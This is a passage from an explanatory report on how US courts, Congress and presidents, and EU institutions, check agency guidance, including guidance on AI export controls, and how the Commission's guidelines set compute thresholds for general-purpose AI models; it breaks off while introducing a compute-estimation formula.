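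The European Data Protection Board had more room to interpret the law than either American agency because "reasonably likely" is a deliberately open phrase. Companies like Meta have a lot of money at stake, but they have little reason to attack the Board's opinion because it gave them a usable route to training.

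## When can a court set guidance aside?

The hospitals that sued HHS over its bulletin on web trackers obtained a ruling on what HIPAA means. Many people who challenge guidance never get such a ruling, because a US federal court will hear them only if the guidance has injured them and counts as a "final" action. Those who meet both conditions can argue that the agency should have sought public comment or that it misread the statute.

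### Which documents courts will review

Unless another statute provides for a lawsuit, the Administrative Procedure Act allows courts to review only "final agency action". The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* sets out the Supreme Court's test from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The agency must have completed its decision-making, and its action must determine someone's rights or obligations or have legal consequences.

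In that case, ranchers and irrigation districts objected to a wildlife agency's opinion recommending minimum water levels in reservoirs to protect endangered fish. The Supreme Court considered the opinion final, even though it looked like advice, because the agency that ran the reservoirs risked penalties for harming the fish if it ignored the opinion.

Most guidance has no such statute behind it, so its legal consequences are harder to identify. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against agencies, looked at practical effects in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000). A 1992 EPA rule required states to include "periodic monitoring" in air pollution permits. Power companies read this as requiring states to add regular tests only where the existing emission standard had none. In 1998 two EPA officials signed a 19-page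 document that told states to check whether existing tests were good enough and to add more if they were not. The companies said that testing a single smokestack could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

The EPA argued that the document was not binding and pointed to a disclaimer in its last paragraph. The court dismissed the disclaimer as boilerplate that the EPA had attached to all its guidance since 1991, and wrote that the rest "reads like a ukase", a tsar's decree. In the court's view, guidance is binding in practice if the agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads firms and states to believe that the agency will reject noncompliant permits. The court ruled that the EPA had in effect amended its 1992 rule, which it could not do without a comment procedure.

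Fourteen years later the same court, the D.C. Circuit, rejected a mining industry challenge to EPA guidance in *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014). In 2011 the EPA had recommended that states impose stricter conditions on water permits for surface coal mines, including a limit on how salty Appalachian streams could become. Mining companies and two states argued that they had no real choice but to comply, because the EPA could object to any permit that ignored its recommendations.

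Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, accepted that applicants might feel pressure because "the writing is on the wall", but he found that the guidance imposed no legal obligation. The EPA had conceded in court that states were free to ignore it, the document contained disclaimers throughout, and there was little evidence yet that the EPA was treating it as binding. A company could sue once it was refused a permit, and the EPA would then have to defend the refusal as if it had never issued the guidance.

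That is a real protection, but it mostly helps companies that can withstand a refusal. Firms that follow the guidance to get their approval, as most of those in Parrillo's study did, have no refusal to challenge. Under the decision, an agency can also avoid review by writing "recommends" instead of "must", while keeping nearly the same pressure on firms. The OCC's November 2026 framework on AI would be very hard to challenge for this reason.

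The Supreme Court has since tended to emphasize practical effects. In 2016 it allowed a challenge to an Army Corps of Engineers finding that a piece of land contained federally protected waters, because a landowner who ignored the finding risked heavy penalties. But agencies can avoid review by leaving the decision to junior officials. In 2016 FTC staff reversed an earlier staff letter and decided that telemarketers who play recorded clips during live calls were making robocalls. The industry sued and lost, because the commission itself could still disagree with its staff. The dissenting judge, whose opinion The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, objected that the majority had considered finality only from the agency's perspective.

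Whether a court will set guidance aside depends largely on where the challenger sues. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, struck down guidance on employers' use of criminal records even though the agency had no power to enforce it against the state that sued. According to *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, the court found it sufficient that the guidance bound the agency's own staff to a position with legal consequences.

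### Rules in disguise, and changes of mind

A challenger who shows that guidance is final has often nearly shown that it required public comment. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit found that an EPA document was final because it had changed the law, and then called the question of whether the EPA should have sought comment "easy". Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, criticises this overlap because the test for whether a court can review guidance repeats the test for whether it is a disguised rule, which seems to prevent challenges to ordinary guidance until the agency enforces it.

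Interpretive rules are a partial exception. A court can find that an interpretive rule is final and did not require comments, and still decide whether the interpretation is right.

Since *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers* (2015), a challenger can't object merely because an agency has reversed an interpretation without seeking public comment. *Perez* did not protect legislative rules labeled as interpretations, though. The U.S. Supreme Court never considered whether the Labor Department's 2010 document was really a legislative rule, because the mortgage bankers had given up that argument. A firm making that argument today would have to show that the new interpretation creates a duty that existing law doesn't contain.

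A challenger could also argue that the agency changed course arbitrarily, without giving reasons or considering those who had relied on the old position. This argument is difficult to win. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained that the FDA's guidance had led them to expect one standard of evidence, and that the agency then applied another when it refused to authorise their products. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the refusals were consistent enough with what the FDA had published.

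### After *Loper Bright*

Under the 1984 case *Chevron*, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

The end of *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright* matters less for guidance than for legislative rules. As Kavanaugh had noted in the mining case, interpretive rules and policy statements often did not get that deference. Agencies mainly earned it through notice and comment. *Loper Bright* therefore removed one advantage of making a legislative rule. For example, a court would now read the 2009 statute behind the FTC's rule on health apps without giving the FTC's view any special weight.

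Judges may still find an agency's interpretation persuasive, especially if it dates from around the time Congress passed the law and has stayed the same since. Guidance that changes with each administration is weak on both timing and consistency. Congress can also give an agency discretion to define a term, and courts must then respect the agency's choice if it stays within that discretion.

In 2025 the Supreme Court extended this approach to private lawsuits in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*. A medical practice had sued McKesson, a healthcare company, over unsolicited advertising faxes. While the case was pending, officials at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced that the statute did not cover faxes received through an online service, which removed part of the claim. The Court ruled that trial judges in such cases do not have to follow the agency's interpretation.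 The FCC's announcement was a formal order, not guidance, but the ruling suggests that someone with a right to sue a company can contest a loosened interpretation in that lawsuit, without suing the agency.

In another 2025 ruling, *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court limited judges' power to issue injunctions that protect people who are not parties to a case. It expressly left open whether courts can cancel an agency action for everyone, which is what they usually do when they set guidance aside.

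### Do courts police tightening more than loosening?

A common argument is that these doctrines favour firms over the people whom regulation protects. It begins with standing, the rule that a plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Firms that have to spend money to comply with a tightened duty are injured, so they can sue. But when an agency loosens a duty, it spreads a small risk over a large public, and few people can show that they in particular have been injured.

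Agencies often loosen duties by promising not to enforce them, and courts presume that they cannot review such decisions. This presumption comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which death-row prisoners asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a use it had never approved. The FDA refused. The Court reasoned that enforcement decisions involve many factors that agencies understand better than judges do, and that an agency does not coerce anyone by doing nothing. If firms can usually get judicial review and the public usually can't, agencies should find it safer to loosen obligations than to tighten them.

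Firms can establish standing more easily than people who lose protection, but they still have to show that the guidance is final, which the mining companies and the telemarketers couldn't do. Firms' main advantage is that they can wait for a refusal or a fine and challenge the interpretation then, while people who lose protection usually have no later decision to appeal.

The finality test also makes it harder to challenge guidance that loosens a duty. In the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020), an environmental group challenged guidance that let state authorities treat a new plant's pollution as negligible if it stayed below certain values. The court dismissed the case, partly because the guidance imposed no obligations on regulated firms and exposed them to no new penalties. Guidance that relaxes a duty will rarely do either. A year earlier, the same court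 dismissed environmental groups' challenge to an EPA memo that made it easier for large polluters to move into a less strictly regulated class.

But the group in the 2020 case had another chance, because each plant needed a permit that opponents could challenge. State authorities could ignore the EPA's values, and had to justify using them in every case. The court put most weight on the freedom to ignore them. Where a statute requires no permit or other decision about individual firms, the public has nothing similar to challenge.

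Whether the premise about the public holds depends heavily on the kind of harm. Pollution injures people in particular places, which helped environmentalists in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2011). The Clean Air Act made large polluters pay fees in regions that missed their deadline for cutting ozone. After industry groups complained, the EPA issued guidance that let eight regions, including Houston and New York, replace the fees with other measures or avoid them by meeting a different ozone standard.

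The environmental group found two members, one near Houston and one in California's San Joaquin Valley, who said that ozone had damaged their health and kept them indoors. The EPA replied that any injury was hypothetical because it might never approve an alternative to the fees. The court disagreed because several regions had already dropped their plans to charge the fees. It set the guidance aside because the EPA had issued it without public comment, and ruled that excusing regions from the fees for meeting the other standard violated the act's plain language.

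Since then, the Supreme Court has made standing harder to prove for people whom an agency does not regulate. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it held that states could not sue over federal guidelines on whom immigration officers should arrest first. In 2024 it unanimously held that doctors could not challenge the FDA's decision to loosen its conditions for the abortion drug mifepristone, since the FDA was not requiring them to do anything. Their medical associations argued that they had to spend money studying and opposing the change, but the court ruled that an organisation can't create its own injury that way.

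The presumption against reviewing non-enforcement has exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion* says a court can review a decision not to enforce if Congress has set standards for when the agency must act, and perhaps also if the agency has adopted a policy so extreme that it abdicates its responsibilities. In *Heckler* the Supreme Court also left open whether a court can review an agency's refusal to act when the agency refuses solely because it believes the law gives it no power. An agency that says the law does not cover a product may therefore be easier to challenge than one that says it will not enforce the law. The FDA took the second approach in January 2026 for software that gives doctors a single recommendation.

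### The e-cigarette case

The strongest counterexample is a tobacco case. In 2009 Congress required the FDA to review new tobacco products before companies sell them, and in 2016 the FDA extended this duty to e-cigarettes. Thousands of products were already on sale. In August 2017 the FDA issued guidance giving their makers until 2021 or 2022 to apply for authorisation and allowing some to keep selling while the agency considered their applications. The American Academy of Pediatrics, several other health organisations and individual doctors sued.

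The FDA defended the delay as enforcement discretion, citing *Heckler*. In 2019, Judge Paul Grimm of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected that defence because the FDA had done more than decline to pursue one company. It had suspended, for years and for a whole industry, a review that Congress required, and had done so without the comment procedure. The judge later gave manufacturers ten months to apply.

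The case shows that non-enforcement can go too far, but it probably isn't a reliable model for other groups. The statute left little doubt about what the FDA had to do. The groups also had an unusual injury, since they needed the information in manufacturers' applications to advise patients and the public. After the mifepristone ruling, a group that relied only on the cost of extra campaigning would probably lack standing. A group that was denied information has a better chance, but only if the law would have made that information public.

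Many of the same groups returned to the Maryland court in 2026 to challenge a new FDA enforcement policy on tobacco, according to FDA Law Blog's *A New FDA Tobacco Enforcement Guidance Lawsuit*. They argue that the FDA has replaced review before sale with a system it invented for checking products afterwards, and that publishing a list of the products concerned gives the industry cover to sell them unlawfully. To get past *Heckler*, they call this an abdication of the agency's responsibilities.

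In these American cases, opponents of looser guidance won about as often as opponents of stricter guidance. That doesn't settle the question, because these are well-known disputes rather than a representative sample, and nobody can count the lawsuits people didn't bring because they lacked standing. The asymmetry argument seems right about who can get into court, but it is much less convincing about how judges rule.

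### Why the EU courts rarely annul guidelines

The EU's treaties rule out most direct challenges to guidance. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU courts can annul acts that are meant to have legal effects, but not recommendations or opinions. In 2014, the Commission recommended how member states should protect people who gamble online. Belgium challenged the recommendation, arguing that the Commission had no power to interfere in gambling policy. In *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P, 2018), the Court of Justice refused to consider the argument because nothing in the recommendation's wording or context made it binding. Advocate General Michal Bobek, an adviser to the Court, had urged it to review recommendations that put pressure on states to comply.

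The Court looks at an act's substance as well as its title. In 1997 it annulled a Commission communication on pension funds because the communication imposed new obligations on member states. This kind of review is the EU's closest equivalent to the American doctrine of rules in disguise. France brought that case, and member states can challenge an act without proving any personal interest. A company or an association normally has to show that an act concerns it directly and individually, which general guidelines almost never do.

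National courts offer a better route. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, published guidelines on how banks should design and sell retail products, and the French banking supervisor, the ACPR, announced that it would follow them. The French banking federation, the FBF, challenged that announcement in a French court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. In *FBF v ACPR* (C-911/19, 2021), the Court confirmed that nobody could ask it directly to annul the guidelines, but it examined their validity because a national court had asked. It also ruled that EU law does not require the person raising the question to be directly and individually concerned, so national law decides who may bring such a case. The federation still lost, because the Court found that the agency had stayed within its powers.

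Companies can also use the Commission's guidelines against it. *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P, 2005) concerned a cartel of district heating pipe makers. The Commission had calculated their fines using guidelines published after most of the cartel's conduct. The Court explained that the Commission limits its own discretion by publishing guidelines. It can't depart from them in a particular case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment, and a company that it treats worse than the guidelines provide can rely on the guidelines in court. But the companies could not insist on the older, milder method, because they should have expected that the Commission might raise its fines.

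### Disputing the AI Act guidelines

Suppose an advertising agency thinks the Commission is wrong to treat a portrait of an invented person as a deepfake. It almost certainly can't ask the EU courts to annul the guidelines. It can publish the portrait without a label, wait for a national authority to fine it, and argue before a national court that a portrait is a deepfake only if the person exists. That court can refer the question to the Court of Justice, and must do so if its decision can't be appealed and the answer isn't already clear. The agency might also find a national authority that has formally adopted the guidelines, as the ACPR did, and challenge the adoption if national law allows. Neither route is quick. A reference to the Court of Justice takes well over a year on average, and the national court must then give its own judgment.

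A company that provides a general-purpose model deals with the Commission directly. If the Commission fines it, the company can go straight to the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The company can also challenge the guidelines as part of that case.

Lenient guidelines protect companies less than *Dansk Rørindustri* suggests, because that ruling binds only the Commission. In *Expedia* (C-226/11, 2012), the Court of Justice allowed the French competition authority to pursue an agreement between companies whose market shares fell below a threshold in a Commission notice. By the same reasoning, a national authority could decide that AI-written source code needs a mark, even though the Commission's guidelines exempt it. The Commission would probably try to dissuade the authority, but the developer could not rely on the guidelines as a defence.

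A citizens' group that considers the same exemption too generous has to find its own route to court. Anyone can complain to a national authority that a company has broken the AI Act, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account, and the Act gives the complainant no right to go to court if the authority does nothing. The GDPR does give complainants that right, and national administrative law may also provide it in some countries.

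Consumer organisations have a better option, because the AI Act is on the list of EU laws that approved organisations can enforce through collective lawsuits against companies. A group could sue a provider whose unmarked output had misled consumers. The provider would cite the guidelines, and the judge could ask the Court of Justice whether they interpret the Act correctly. McKesson's opponents had much the same option in the United States, and both routes require someone whom the company has already harmed. This route would be harder to use for the duties on the most capable models, because many of those duties are meant to prevent accidents before they happen. The Act gives companies that build products on those models, but not the general public, a formal right to complain.

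## What checks exist outside the courts?

Unlike a plaintiff in federal court, a member of Congress can object to guidance without showing an injury. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel guidance by a majority vote in each chamber if the president agrees. Presidents can also set conditions for the guidance their agencies issue. In the EU, Parliament and the Council can't cancel the Commission's guidelines, though other bodies can comment on them or investigate how the Commission wrote them.

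### How Congress cancels guidance

The act's definition of a "rule" covers most guidance, including the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter on model risk. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The agency sends the rule to both chambers and the GAO, with a short description and a proposed effective date. The rule may not take effect before then.
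2. If the agency sends nothing, a member of Congress can ask the GAO whether the document is a rule. If the GAO concludes that it is, a senator can place the opinion in the Congressional Record, and the Senate counts from that date.
3. Members have 60 days to introduce a resolution of disapproval. Weekends count, but breaks of more than three days under an adjournment resolution don't.
4. The Senate has 60 days of session to use a fast track. After 20 calendar days, 30 senators can force the resolution out of committee. Senators can debate it for up to ten hours, but they can't amend or filibuster it, and a simple majority passes it. The House has no fast track, so its leaders normally decide whether members vote.
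5. The president signs or vetoes the resolution. Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

If the session of Congress ends before the periods run out, they restart in the next session. Once a resolution becomes law, the guidance is treated as though it had never taken effect. The agency may not issue anything "substantially the same" unless a later statute allows it. The act fixes the wording of the resolution, so Congress can reject a document but can't rewrite it.

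### Why Congress rarely uses it on guidance

GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* lists the 43 rules that Congress had cancelled under the Act by October 2026. Only one is a stand-alone guidance document, a 2013 bulletin in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned companies that buy car loans from dealers that they could be liable if the dealers' mark-ups discriminated against some borrowers. Congress cancelled it in May 2018, more than five years later.

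The president's signature is the main obstacle. Presidents seldom give up a position their own agencies have just taken. Biden, for example, vetoed the resolution against the SEC's bulletin on crypto custody. All 43 cancellations came within two years of the White House changing parties. By then, a new president can more easily remove the predecessor's guidance by having the agency withdraw it, as SEC staff did with the crypto bulletin.

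A resolution still bars the reissue of similar guidance, but the ban's reach is unclear because the Congressional Review Act doesn't define "substantially the same". *Appeals court to reconsider key Congressional Review Act prohibition* (Guillén, 2026) reports that a full appeals court will reconsider a panel's 2025 decision on the question.

Agencies also face little pressure to submit guidance to Congress. Brannon and Carey find that agencies fairly consistently submit rules that went through notice and comment, but are less consistent with other documents. Most courts that have considered the question refuse to hear claims that an agency failed to submit a rule. An agency that doesn't submit a document still risks having it overturned years later, as Congress did with the car-loan bulletin.

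### A press release about AI exports

Democratic senators have recently used the GAO procedure against guidance that loosens duties. On 18 May 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren placed a GAO opinion on AI export controls in the Congressional Record.

In January 2025 the Department of Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced AI chips and the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of the most advanced AI models. Most of its requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, under a new administration, Commerce announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, so the press release changed only how Commerce would apply it.

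GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress, because it covered every exporter, applied from then on and changed the department's approach. GAO also concluded that the planned repeal was not yet a rule, because Commerce had taken none of the formal steps to carry it out.

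Commerce had objected that its announcement was not final, citing the case the telemarketers lost against the FTC. The GAO replied that courts use the finality test to decide when a private party can sue, and that the test has no bearing on what Congress may review. So Congress can review a loosening even if courts would probably refuse to hear a challenge to it.

An agency's decision to relax enforcement does not always count as a rule. In 2024 the GAO found that the Department of Education's twelve-month pause in reporting missed student loan payments to credit bureaus was not a rule. Payments remained due and interest kept accruing, so the department had changed only when it would enforce the duty. Commerce, by contrast, was treating its rule as if it had already repealed it. In January 2026 the GAO also classified as a rule a press statement in which the credit union regulator stopped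 requiring some credit unions to report their overdraft fee income.

The law firm Pillsbury points out that the AI Diffusion Rule is still legally in force and that the government has five years to bring a case over a violation. Exporters who relied on the press release therefore face some risk, mostly from a future administration. To cancel the non-enforcement policy, Congress would have to pass a resolution and President Trump would have to sign it, reversing his own administration. Even then, Commerce would not have to bring any particular case.

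The procedure is still useful to a minority party, because 30 senators can force a vote. In December 2025 Senator Michael Bennet placed a GAO opinion on Commerce's changes to a broadband grant programme in the Congressional Record. The following March, Warren and ten other Democrats introduced *S. J. Res. 112* (U.S. Senate, 2026) against the one-year suspension of a measure extending export controls to affiliates of certain listed companies.

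### Presidential orders

Presidents can control guidance more directly, but their successors can undo those controls. In 2007 President George W. Bush issued an order extending White House review of regulations to significant guidance, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget published a bulletin on good guidance practices. President Obama revoked Bush's order in 2009. *Restoring Good Guidance Practices*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says that agencies essentially ignored the bulletin afterwards.

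In October 2019, President Trump issued Executive Order 13891, which told agencies to put their guidance in searchable public databases and to adopt regulations on how they issue it. The order also called for public comment on significant guidance. Thirty-two departments and agencies adopted the regulations. President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2021 and told agencies to rescind the regulations.

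HHS gave the most detailed reasons for doing so. It argued that the procedures were a burden and reduced its flexibility, and it objected even to putting a disclaimer on each document saying that the document may lack the force of law. The Competitive Enterprise Institute thinks HHS exaggerated the burden and mainly wanted to avoid oversight. The charge of exaggeration seems too harsh, since HHS was then issuing guidance on a pandemic that changed month by month, but adding a one-line disclaimer takes almost no effort.

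As of 30 May 2026, Trump had not restored the portal requirement in his second term. Two staff members of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian legal group, called for its return that day in the Washington Examiner's *Backdoor rulemaking* (2026). They noted that a Biden-era Justice Department rule lifting restrictions on guidance was also still in effect.

Trump restricted new guidance through a January 2025 order that tells agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they issue a new one. The order defines regulations to include guidance, so an agency that wants to tighten a duty through guidance must identify existing rules or guidance to repeal, while an agency that withdraws guidance does not. The order therefore posed little obstacle to the agencies that wrote the April 2026 guidance on bank models.

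### What EU institutions can do

Parliament and the Council have a stronger veto than Congress does, but only over binding acts. If the Commission adopts a delegated act under the AI Act, for example to change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either institution stops the act, and no president has to sign it. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

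Neither the European Parliament nor the Council can veto the Commission's guidelines. Members of Parliament can question the Commission or pass a non-binding resolution. Parliament and the Council could overrule an interpretation by amending the AI Act, but only the Commission can propose the amendment.

The other EU checks are advisory. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, can give written opinions on the Commission's guidelines. The Commission has reason to listen, since those states' authorities will enforce much of the Act. An advisory forum includes companies, civil society and academics, and anyone can respond to public consultations.

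The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, on its own initiative or after a complaint from anyone living in the EU. Someone could complain that the Commission had ignored its own rules on consultation or refused to release documents. The Ombudsman can recommend changes and report to Parliament, but can't annul guidelines or rule on what the AI Act means.

### Do agencies use guidance to avoid making rules?

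The case for stronger checks depends largely on whether agencies choose guidance to avoid notice and comment. According to a review in Jotwell, the legal scholar Todd Rakoff noticed an apparent shift towards guidance in 2000. Others suspected that agencies were reacting to the growing burden of making rules.

Raso (2010), in *Strategic or Sincere?*, made the first large-scale attempt to test the suspicion that agency leaders use guidance strategically, with data agencies produced under Bush's 2007 order. If the suspicion were right, the amount of guidance they issue should vary with their time in office, the preferences of Congress and the president, and the likelihood of a lawsuit. Raso also measured how much significant guidance agencies issued compared with rules, and whether they used it for ideologically important policies. None of the three tests supported the suspicion. Raso concluded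 that agencies do not frequently abuse guidance, and that anyone who wants to restrict it should first produce evidence that they do.

This is the best statistical evidence available, but it has limits. Raso acknowledged that the question can only be approached indirectly. The 2007 data relied on agencies to identify their own significant guidance, and an agency that wanted to hide a policy had a motive to leave it out. The study is also more than sixteen years old, so it predates nearly all the recent disputes over guidance. Abuse can also be rare but serious, as with the EPA's 1998 document on pollution permits.

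Parrillo reached a similar conclusion about motives from interviews, a method with quite different weaknesses. Together the two studies make widespread bad faith unlikely.

Critics of guidance often cite its volume. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* (2026) counts more than 73,000 federal guidance documents in fall 2020 and almost 110,000 by summer 2022, an increase of 46%. According to the paper, the total has stayed at roughly that level since. The Foundation has an interest in the result because it represents businesses and property owners against agencies and wants Congress to use the Congressional Review Act more.

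The counting method is a bigger problem than the motive. *How agencies make law without making law* (Caruso, 2026) explains that the figures come from documents that agencies had catalogued after Trump's 2019 order. The total rises as agencies add old documents to the catalogue, so the 46% increase could partly reflect better record-keeping. After Biden revoked the order, agencies no longer had to keep the lists current, so the flat total since 2022 may not mean much either. The count also gives a technical manual the same weight as a document that changes an industry's duties.

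The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) instead counts notices in the Federal Register, finding 19,280 in 2025, down 24% from 2024. Many are trivial, and the institute acknowledges that much important guidance never appears in the Register. So "more than 100,000" is a reasonable guess at how much guidance exists, but neither count shows whether agencies are increasingly using guidance to avoid making rules.

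### What critics and defenders want

Some critics think agencies use guidance to impose duties that Congress never approved. Caruso gives the example of Richard Schok, whose company, Flowline Alaska, bought 455 acres for storing pipes. The Army Corps of Engineers put 200 of them off limits as protected waters, relying on regional guidance that allowed permafrost to count as wetland. Schok argued that an older national manual, which the public had helped to shape, took precedence. He lost at every level, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019. The Foundation wants agencies to put guidance that works like a binding rule through notice and comment and submit it to Congress.

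Critics who fear hidden deregulation point to cases like the AI Diffusion Rule, in which an agency suspended a binding rule for a whole industry with a press release. Critics who fear hidden regulation share some of this concern, despite their different politics. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, for example, also complains that agencies have used guidance to avoid enforcing existing laws. But a remedy such as a ten-for-one repeal requirement makes only new burdens harder to issue, so it satisfies the critics of hidden regulation and makes hidden deregulation worse.

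Defenders of flexibility repeat the argument behind the 1946 exemption, that agencies will keep their interpretations to themselves if publishing them is too burdensome. *Domesticating Guidance* (Strauss, 2019) describes guidance as informing the public how an agency intends to carry out its responsibilities. If agencies no longer published it, officials could quietly stop enforcing a duty, and outsiders would have no document to comment on, print in the Congressional Record or challenge.

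Five proposals come up most often, or follow from these complaints. They differ a lot in cost and in what they would catch.

| Proposal | Main cost | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment period | Weeks or months of delay, and staff time | Mistakes and side effects that officials overlooked | Harm to people who lack the time or money to comment |
| Public register with version history | Low, once an agency has built it | Quiet edits, withdrawals and documents nobody could find | Unwritten enforcement practice |
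| Expiry dates | Regular reviews, and uncertainty as the date approaches | Guidance that has become outdated | Bad guidance that officials renew without thinking |
| Stated reasons for each change | Some staff time | Reversals that the agency can't justify | Reasons that are true but uninformative |
| Independent review of loosening | A new body, or more work for an existing one, and delay | Loosened duties that nobody can challenge in court | Tightening, and non-enforcement that nobody announces |

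A register with version history is the best value of the five. The web version of Commerce's press release stated that it had "announced" a repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, while the linked PDF used "initiated." The difference left unclear whether the repeal had already happened, and a year later the GAO still had to sort it out. With a register, exporters could see which text was current and what had changed. The 2019 portals were a start, but Trump's order didn't last long enough to show whether agencies would maintain them.

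Requiring regulators to give reasons would add little work. Such a duty would have pushed the bank regulators to explain why the novelty of generative AI called for less guidance. They might still have written a paragraph of boilerplate, but critics in Congress and the press would have had an argument to answer.

Comment periods catch more problems but take more work. Requiring them for every FAQ and staff letter would give agencies a strong incentive to stop putting guidance in writing. It makes more sense to reserve them for guidance with large effects, as the FDA's procedure is meant to do, though someone then has to decide which effects are large. The FDA's January 2026 documents on medical software show how much this approach depends on its exceptions.

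Expiry dates are the proposal most likely to backfire. The 2011 letter on bank models lasted fifteen years, and a five-year limit would have made regulators reconsider it long before generative AI. But if they had been too busy in 2016, the letter would have lapsed, and banks would have lost their main guide to testing models without anyone deciding that they should. Expiry dates work better for promises not to enforce a duty. When such a promise lapses, the full duty returns, and an agency that wants to keep the relief has to defend it again.

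When guidance loosens AI obligations, the people who lose protection often can't sue. Independent review addresses that gap. In the United States, the GAO is an obvious candidate because it already examines guidance for Congress, but it would be slow. It took nearly six months after Warren's request just to decide whether Commerce's press release was a rule, and it would need longer to judge whether a policy was sound.

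Reviewing only guidance that loosens obligations would also make the system favour stricter duties. Firms would object, with some justification, because an agency can misread a statute in either direction. The argument for this approach is that firms can usually challenge stricter guidance in court eventually. But firms that depend on an agency's approval often comply with guidance they consider unlawful, so they would also have a claim to independent review.

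## How do the EU's guidelines change the duties of AI model developers?

Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is in the systemic-risk category, the provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

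The EU AI Act does not specify exactly which models count as general-purpose AI, when a developer's duties begin or how to measure training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties took effect, answer these questions. Some of the answers relieve companies of duties, and few outsiders can challenge that kind of change. Others extend duties to training and internal use, and the first enforcement dispute over these rules is about how far they apply to testing.

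### Which version applies

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026 in one place and to 28 April 2026 in another. A revision is unlikely, because the content the firm describes matches the 2025 text, and the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still carries the date 18 July 2025.

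The July 2026 date is probably an error for July 2025. The April 2026 date is harder to explain, but it may be when the Commission formally adopted the translated versions. The Commission approved only the content of a draft in July 2025 and has since published the text in all 24 official languages. The download page gives no adoption date, and nothing suggests that the substance changed.

The Commission consulted the public from 22 April to 22 May 2025 and showed member states an earlier version of the guidelines on 30 June. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the public saw only a "Preliminary Approach" in the call for comments, not a draft.

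### A number in the Act and a number in the guidelines

The 10²³ FLOP threshold for a general-purpose model is only in the guidelines, whereas the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk is in the Act. The Commission thought it could not list the tasks that a general-purpose model must be able to perform, so it used training compute and the type of output instead. It based the number on a recital in the Act's preamble, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission estimated the compute used to train eight models of roughly that size and settled on 10²³ FLOP as typical.

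The consultation had proposed a threshold of 10²², a tenth of the final figure. In a footnote, the Commission explains that its earlier examples included models that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, and that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. Between May and July 2025, any company with a model between the two figures therefore lost a set of likely duties, although the Act did not change.

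The compute threshold doesn't fit the recital very well. One of the Commission's eight examples has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), yet it used only 7.5×10²² FLOP and falls below the threshold. Another has 600 million parameters, fewer than the recital mentions, but exceeds the threshold at 1.3×10²³ FLOP. The Commission treats the test as indicative, which helps with such cases. A model built only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually capable model below the threshold can be general-purpose.

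The Commission counts computer code as text when it applies the output part of the test, but its later guidelines on marking AI output exclude source code. Each reading serves the purpose of its own provision, but a developer can't assume that a word means the same thing in two sets of guidelines on the same Act.

Guidance also affects how easily a provider can contest the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The Act lets a provider argue that its model does not pose systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold. Systemic risk comes from "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission does not treat that level as fixed. As the best models improve, the provider of a model trained with 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP has a stronger argument that its model has fallen behind them.

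A provider that argues its model should be exempt from the extra duties has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the extra duties end. Accepting such arguments generously would work much like raising the threshold one model at a time, without giving Parliament or the Council a chance to object. The Commission can also impose the extra duties by designating a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold.

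### Counting the compute

The Act's threshold refers to the cumulative computation used to train a model, and the Commission offers two ways to estimate it. One multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach:

C = N × L × H × U

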